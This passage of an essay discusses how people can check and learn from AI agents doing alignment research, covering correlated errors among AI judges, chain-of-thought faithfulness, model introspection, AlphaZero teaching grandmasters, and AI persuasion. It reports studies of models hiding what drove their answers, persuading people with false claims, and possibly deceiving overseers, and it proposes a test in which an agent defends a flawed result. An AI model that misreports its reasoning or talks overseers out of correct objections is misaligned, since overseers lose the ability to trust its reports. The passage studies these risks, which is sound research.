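This objection is strong when it comes to extending and adapting results. AARs already continue each other's work from short notes, and a copy that improves a training method is useful even if no person knows how it did so. The objection is weaker for criticism, because a copy that shares the first agent's intuitions will probably share its blind spots. Litvak ran the same models three times on each paper, and the extra runs found no additional errors, although more varied settings might have.

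Using different models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers and measured how often they made the same mistakes. They use a standard formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges based on small, freely downloadable models had a correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. By the same formula, a thousand judges with that correlation would be worth less than 1.8.

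The three leading models were right about 92% of the time, but all three made the same error nearly eight times as often as independent judges would have. If several of them approve a safety assessment, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, and shared errors are the most likely to get through.

Several other studies support this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges favour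 models similar to themselves. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two independent votes.

Litvak's result seems to conflict with this, because pooling all the AI reviewers raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. But Litvak counted an error as found if any system mentioned it, whereas a panel of judges votes, so the majority can outvote the one judge that is right. After pooling, people still have to sort the real errors from the false alarms, and the best system alone produced 512 comments on the ten papers. Litvak didn't measure this sorting.

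However good the AI critics are, people still have to decide what a test should measure, how much risk is acceptable and whether to deploy a model. They also have to decide whether to trust the critics, which they can't settle by asking the critics. Carlsmith suggests that people could let automated research run and step in only when they see a problem, but they would have to recognise the problem in time.

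They probably don't need everything the agent knows to do this. In the example of the ten studies, one sentence about the untested assumption would have been more useful than the details of all ten. Bowkis and colleagues propose that agents periodically produce a few new studies designed to capture the main lessons of a much larger body of work. They would score these studies by whether a separate agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the rest. This scoring might favor studies that only agents can learn from, so it would make sense for people to do some of the predicting.

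### Keeping the critic independent

More background can also make someone a worse critic. A critic who learns to see a problem as the agent sees it may also learn to ignore what the agent ignored. In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft engineers carefully verified that autopilots met their specifications, yet some aircraft flew into the ground with the autopilot working as designed, because the crew had misunderstood what it was doing. Researchers who studied how people use machines, and who did not start from the specification, identified the problem.

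There is some evidence of a similar effect in AI critics. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each, usually changing only about 2% of the text. They asked models to pick the sounder design in each pair, showing the pair in both orders. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. When a model was right in only one order, it had usually read the sound design first. Ebadian and colleagues suggest that reading the flawed design first distorts a model's view of the sound one, though they have no clear explanation.

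The models tended to favour a flawed design if it described the flaw precisely, disclosed it openly or followed common practice. One model accepted a design that leaked information the method should not have had, because its description at least disclosed the leak. A fuller account of an agent's choices could mislead a critic in the same way, by making a bad choice look well considered.

Even a less skilled outsider can add something. Hossain and colleagues added five weak judges, each right about two-thirds of the time, to a panel of six leading models. The panel's effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and its majority vote improved slightly, from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three best models alone scored 93.3%, so the weak judges' independence did not fully make up for their lower ability.

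A critic can get some of the benefit of both positions by taking them in order. Before reading the agent's explanation, the critic would write down what must be true for the result to hold, and then search the record to see which of those things the agent tested. In the example of the ten studies, an outsider might well have asked whether the model could tell it was being tested, and could then have searched the record to see whether the agent had checked.

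## Can AI systems teach people what they know?

A critic could question an agent instead of searching its record, asking what it checked, why it set the threshold at 40 words, or which ideas it dismissed without trying them. By asking enough questions, the critic might also pick up some of the agent's judgment. But the agent would have to be able to say what it knows, and people would have to learn from its answers. Researchers have mostly tested these two abilities separately.

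### Do a model's stated reasons match the real ones?

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer. Researchers commonly measure it by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

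*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 freely downloadable models that write out their reasoning before answering. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A second grading method raised the top model's rate to 97.6% but lowered another model's from 81.0% to 71.9%.

The answer that users see is much less informative than the reasoning text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two and found that the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. Neither mentioned it in another 11.8%, so someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time. A finished report is more like the answer than the reasoning, which is a good reason to hand over the reasoning text as well.

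An explanation that leaves out a hint can still be accurate in what it does say. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three small models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. An agent might, for example, say it dropped an experiment because of the cost but omit that an earlier version had failed. The cost may have been a real reason, but someone deciding whether to run the experiment also needs to know about the failure.

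Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected answers in which models had taken plainly illogical shortcuts without admitting it, then had the same models grade the reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended reasoning turned off, found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its answers that people had confirmed were faulty. It also flagged 40 other answers in which no error had been confirmed, so its criticism was mainly useful for showing people where to look.

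### Why an explanation may come after the fact

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, worked by applying written rules, so it could explain its advice by listing the rules it had used. A language model has no such list, so when someone asks why it chose something, it generates an answer the same way it generates any other text. Its training has made it good at producing reasons that sound right, but nothing in this process guarantees that they reflect the computation behind the choice.

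*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the models' rationalisations with experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices. Human experts can therefore mislead their students without meaning to, but the students may still learn a lot by watching them work.

An AAR questioned a week later would have only its memory file and code to work from, much as a person would. If the reason for the 40-word threshold isn't in the file, the agent can only offer a hypothesis. The hypothesis may be a good one, because the agent has the same weights as when it chose the threshold, but someone should test it. Chen and colleagues' mini-papers avoid part of this problem because the agent writes them before it sees the score.

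### Can a model describe its own habits?

An agent's research taste is a set of tendencies, such as trying cheap experiments first or giving up on an idea after two failures. Some experiments suggest that models can report tendencies nobody has described to them. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then called themselves risk-seeking when asked.

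*Self-Interpretability* (2025) went further by training models to have new, complicated preferences with exact numerical weights. For example, a model choosing between two flats might have learned to give size three times as much weight as the view. The models could then report these weights with substantial accuracy, although they couldn't look back at their own choices. Further training made the reports more accurate.

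A model has what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls privileged access if it can learn things about itself that outsiders can't reliably work out from its behaviour. The evidence that models have such access is mixed. In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, a model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to use information that its behaviour alone did not reveal. But Song and colleagues found that models guessed their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they guessed other models' temperatures.

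*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a more mundane explanation for some of the positive results. A model may describe its own internal states better than another model can because it already works with them, whereas the other model would first have to translate them. This matters less for a handoff, since an accurate description is useful whether or not it counts as introspection.

The results are much worse for ordinary behaviour that experimenters didn't train into the models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often models showed behaviours such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool, and asked the models to predict these rates.

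| What the model predicted | Correlation with its actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own behaviour, from a general description | 0.04 |
| Its own behaviour, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The behaviour of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the items | 0.28 |

Other models' predictions of their own behaviour matched the target model's behaviour at least as well as the target's predictions did. The most capable models showed no detectable advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Training a model on a record of its behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but the gains did not carry over broadly, and the training also changed the behaviour.

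Research taste is probably closer to these ordinary habits than to a single preference that researchers have just trained into a model. An agent asked how it chooses experiments might therefore describe how a good researcher chooses them, rather than how it chooses them itself. People could check this fairly easily by asking the agent which experiments it would pick in 50 new situations, asking a different model to predict the same picks, and comparing both sets of predictions with what the agent actually does. If the other model predicts just as well, people learn nothing extra from the agent's account of itself.

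Training agents to give better accounts of themselves can fail even when their reports are correct. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), models trained in the usual way on examples of correct self-reports learned to produce the reports without using the internal signal the reports were supposed to describe. Changing that signal during training fixed the problem. But the task used simple signals that the researchers could control, and nobody knows which signals make up an agent's research taste.

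### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A system that can't describe its knowledge may still be able to teach by example. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero doesn't use language, so the researchers had to find the concepts it had learned inside its network.

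They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before choosing one. The researchers compared the network's internal activity along the continuation it chose with its activity along worse ones, and looked for a direction **v** that separated them:

**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

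Here **z**ₜ⁺ is the activity after *t* moves of the chosen continuation, and **z**ₜ⁻ is the activity after *t* moves of a worse one. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The method favours directions with few non-zero numbers, so that each direction represents a single idea as far as possible. Schut and colleagues call such a direction a concept. Other positions where the same inequalities hold serve as examples of the concept.

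A test of teachability removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For each concept, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished version in the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They kept the concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

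A second filter tested for novelty by checking whether patterns in AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct a concept better than patterns in human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The human students were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

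| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from choosing AlphaZero's move 25% of the time to choosing it 47% of the time. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One of the puzzles shows why a list of moves would have been a poor lesson. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3 anyway. The pawn's advance weakened the Black king, so the detour was not the waste of time it looks like. In the continuation AlphaZero had calculated, White later sacrifices its queen and ends up better placed, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its old square.

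The study has no comparison group. Four other grandmasters might also have improved after studying equally strange moves from unrelated positions, simply by learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. The study is best seen as a proof of concept, which is how Schut and colleagues describe it.

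Even so, it is the most direct evidence that people can learn from a machine something that nobody has put into words, although the learning was incomplete. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but did not choose it. They had found the right idea but lacked the judgment to prefer it, so telling them that the move existed would not have helped.

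A similar method might work in alignment research. People could study pairs of experiments, see which one an agent chose and what happened, and then try to predict its choices on new pairs. This is much easier in chess, because AlphaZero can supply any number of examples and is known to play better than its pupils. An agent's choice of experiment may be wrong, and finding out could take days of computing. The chess pupils also had decades of experience, and a less skilled player might have learned nothing from four examples.

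### Do more capable models teach better?

Chess programs can teach without words, but most AI agents will explain themselves in conversation. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people retain a model's explanations when they no longer have access to it. 118 people discussed strategies for solving a problem with a language model, then implemented a solution alone. This separates what people had understood from what the model could do for them.

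Models with better benchmark scores tended to produce better results, but the relationship was inconsistent, with clear exceptions. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability that developers would have to train for specifically. Developers therefore can't assume that the agent that does the best research will also explain it best.

An experiment suggests one reason. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) had computer programs teach 480 people to sort the cells of a grid into categories by revealing the category of a few well-chosen cells. Some programs represented the grid much as the pupils did, while others had a scrambled version of it and so chose less helpful examples. The paper measured the similarity between teacher and pupil by correlating how far apart each would place every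 pair of cells.

Sucholutsky and colleagues estimated that pupils would learn about as much from a program that mislabelled 40% of cells but had a similarity of 0.8 as from one that made no mistakes but had a similarity of 0.3. The exact trade-off is uncertain because they calculated the effect of errors after an experiment in which everyone learned from error-free programs. The task was also very simple, but the result fits the common experience of learning more from a fellow student than from a brilliant lecturer.

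A teacher also has to know what the pupil will find hard. In a study reported by The Decoder (*The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand where human learners struggle*), more than 20 language models, including GPT-5, were poor at estimating how difficult exam questions would be for human students, even when the models could easily answer the questions themselves. An agent with the same weakness might carefully explain a standard training technique but skip the unusual step its reader needed help with.

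### A trial with novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can help people learn practical skills in a biology laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025. Everyone worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

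The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

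Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Collins's idea of ostensive knowledge would predict this, since a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the weeks, people who used the models found them less helpful, while those without them increasingly believed that models would have helped.

How well AI teaches hands-on skills may be a poor guide to how well it can teach research judgment. Alignment researchers should find it easier to learn from an agent than the novices did in some respects, because they would start with years of relevant training and could look at the same code and transcripts as the agent. A model teaching a hands-on skill can't feel how someone holds an instrument or see a mistake as it happens. But research judgment would be harder to learn in another respect, because an assessor could check the outcomes the novices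 worked towards, and there is no comparable outcome to check when judging whether a test of deception measures deception.

The trial does give a general reason for caution. The models did well on biology benchmarks, sometimes better than experts, but gave the people using them little measurable benefit. This was partly because participants had trouble getting accurate, specific answers from the models, which also made many errors on one task. Current models are considerably more capable, so a repeat of the trial might turn out differently.

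### A tutor that keeps track of its pupil

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that models should actively help people understand them. Interpretability usually means inspecting a model's internal parts. In agentic interpretability, the model holds a long conversation with the user, keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and chooses its explanations accordingly. The user gradually comes to understand the model better.

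The grandmasters, by contrast, all got the same kind of lesson, whatever they found difficult. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, invent a name for the missing idea, and set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The player could also ask it questions.

Another example from Kim and colleagues is close to a handoff of alignment research. Developers would train a model on a project's whole history, including its experiments, code changes, failures and discussions. Anyone who joined later could question the model, and it would point out things they hadn't thought to ask about. The examples are hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues did not build or test such a system.

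They expect interactive teaching to be hard to evaluate because each person's replies change what the model says next. No two people get the same lesson, so researchers can't test one explanation on many people and compare the results, as they could with an ordinary method. This also makes it difficult to repeat the experiment or isolate what made the difference. People vary in background and in how they like to learn, and models can respond quite differently to small changes in wording. Simulating the pupils with other models would be cheaper, but the results would need checking with real people.

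No one can directly measure how well a person understands a model, so Kim and colleagues suggest testing the person's predictions. If an agent has successfully taught someone what it considers a promising experiment, that person should be able to sort new experiments as the agent would. When the agent's verdict isn't available, researchers could measure whether the person improves at a real task, for example by checking whether a chess player's rating goes up.

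The proposal is also limited by how well models can describe themselves. Kim and colleagues write, "Models do not know why they behave as they do." They suggest that the person and the model could find out together, with the person posing hypothetical cases and the model responding until a pattern emerges. For example, someone could ask the agent how it would set the word threshold for a model with longer answers, and then for one that often refuses. The replies might reveal a rule that the agent could not state when asked directly.

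Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may not suit a model that is trying to deceive its user, and they recommend inspecting the model's internals for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest altering parts of the model while questioning it, which would make a false account harder to keep consistent. The difficulty with deceptive models is serious for alignment research, where one purpose of checking an agent's work is to find out whether the agent is trustworthy.

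### When a good teacher is also persuasive

A model that can predict what a listener believes and which examples will work can use this to persuade as well as to teach. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British policy. The AI systems shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared.

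The amount of information seems to explain most of this lead. An AI system made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Across the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

Listeners were poor at telling false claims from true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. So when people feel they understand an AAR's method after talking with it, that is weak evidence that they do.

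These listeners were members of the public, and the AI systems had instructions to persuade them. Alignment researchers talking to an agent about its own experiments would know more about the subject and can ask for the data. But they would also hear many detailed claims from a fluent source, often with too little time to check each one. They could protect themselves by asking for predictions they can test, which is partly how the Glasgow physicists came to trust their visitor from Moscow.

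The study also unintentionally tested teaching. Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI system, reread their own conversations and see what it would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

Much of the AI system's advantage was speed, which nobody could have learned from it. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its normal replies were about 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Likewise, an AAR that found its method by trying 150 methods may have no special skill to pass on.

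### A test for alignment research

An experiment could directly measure how much people lose when they get only an agent's findings. It would use several finished AAR projects and randomly assign researchers to three groups. The first group would get only the method and its scores. The second would get the full research record. The third would get the method and scores and talk with the agent, which could consult the record. Everyone would have the same time and computing power.

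Each researcher would then do three things:

1. **Extend the method.** They would try to improve it within a fixed computing budget, and the organisers would score the outcome on a benchmark that neither the agent nor the researchers had used.
2. **Adapt it to a different model.** Before running anything, they would predict where the method will work and where it will fail. The organisers would score these predictions as well as the adapted method.
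3. **Find planted errors.** On separate projects, they would look for mistakes in the code, badly chosen tests and missing failed runs. False alarms would count against them.

If the agent's memory file still describes the original experiment, the agent may give away a planted error, so the organisers would have to alter the file too. In another version, they could instruct the agent to defend the flawed result, to find out how easily it can talk researchers out of a correct objection.

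A fourth group would make the results easier to interpret. Its members would talk to a different model that had read the record but had not done the research. If they did as well as people who talked to the original agent, the agent's experience would have added nothing beyond what it wrote down. If both conversation groups did better than the group with the full record, the benefit would probably come from having help with a long document. The organisers should also ask participants how well they think they understood the work and compare their answers with their scores.

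The experiment would be expensive but feasible. Suppose researchers with the bare result find 50% of the planted errors and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. Each group then needs about 93 independent attempts to find an error. If each person looks for ten errors, and success on one has a correlation of 0.2 with success on another, the ten attempts provide as much information as about 3.6 independent ones. Each group would therefore need about 26 people, or 104 for all four. Comparing more than one pair of groups, or looking for smaller differences, would require more people.

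Researchers have already tried parts of this design. In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, 288 people predicted house prices with an AI's help. Those whose AI showed its decision rules, especially simple ones, later made better predictions on their own. People learned better how much weight to give the AI's advice when the AI was less transparent or more complicated. This suggests that the best handoff may depend on whether the recipient wants to extend a method or only has to decide whether to rely on it.

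*The Last Human-Written Paper* tested a full record only on AI agents. Suh and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood a run, not how well they actually understood it. Bowkis and colleagues have proposed, but not run, a test of continuing a finished project from its notes. The study by Shi and colleagues came closest to the conversation group, since participants had to work alone after talking to a model, but they were solving problems of their own rather than taking over existing research.
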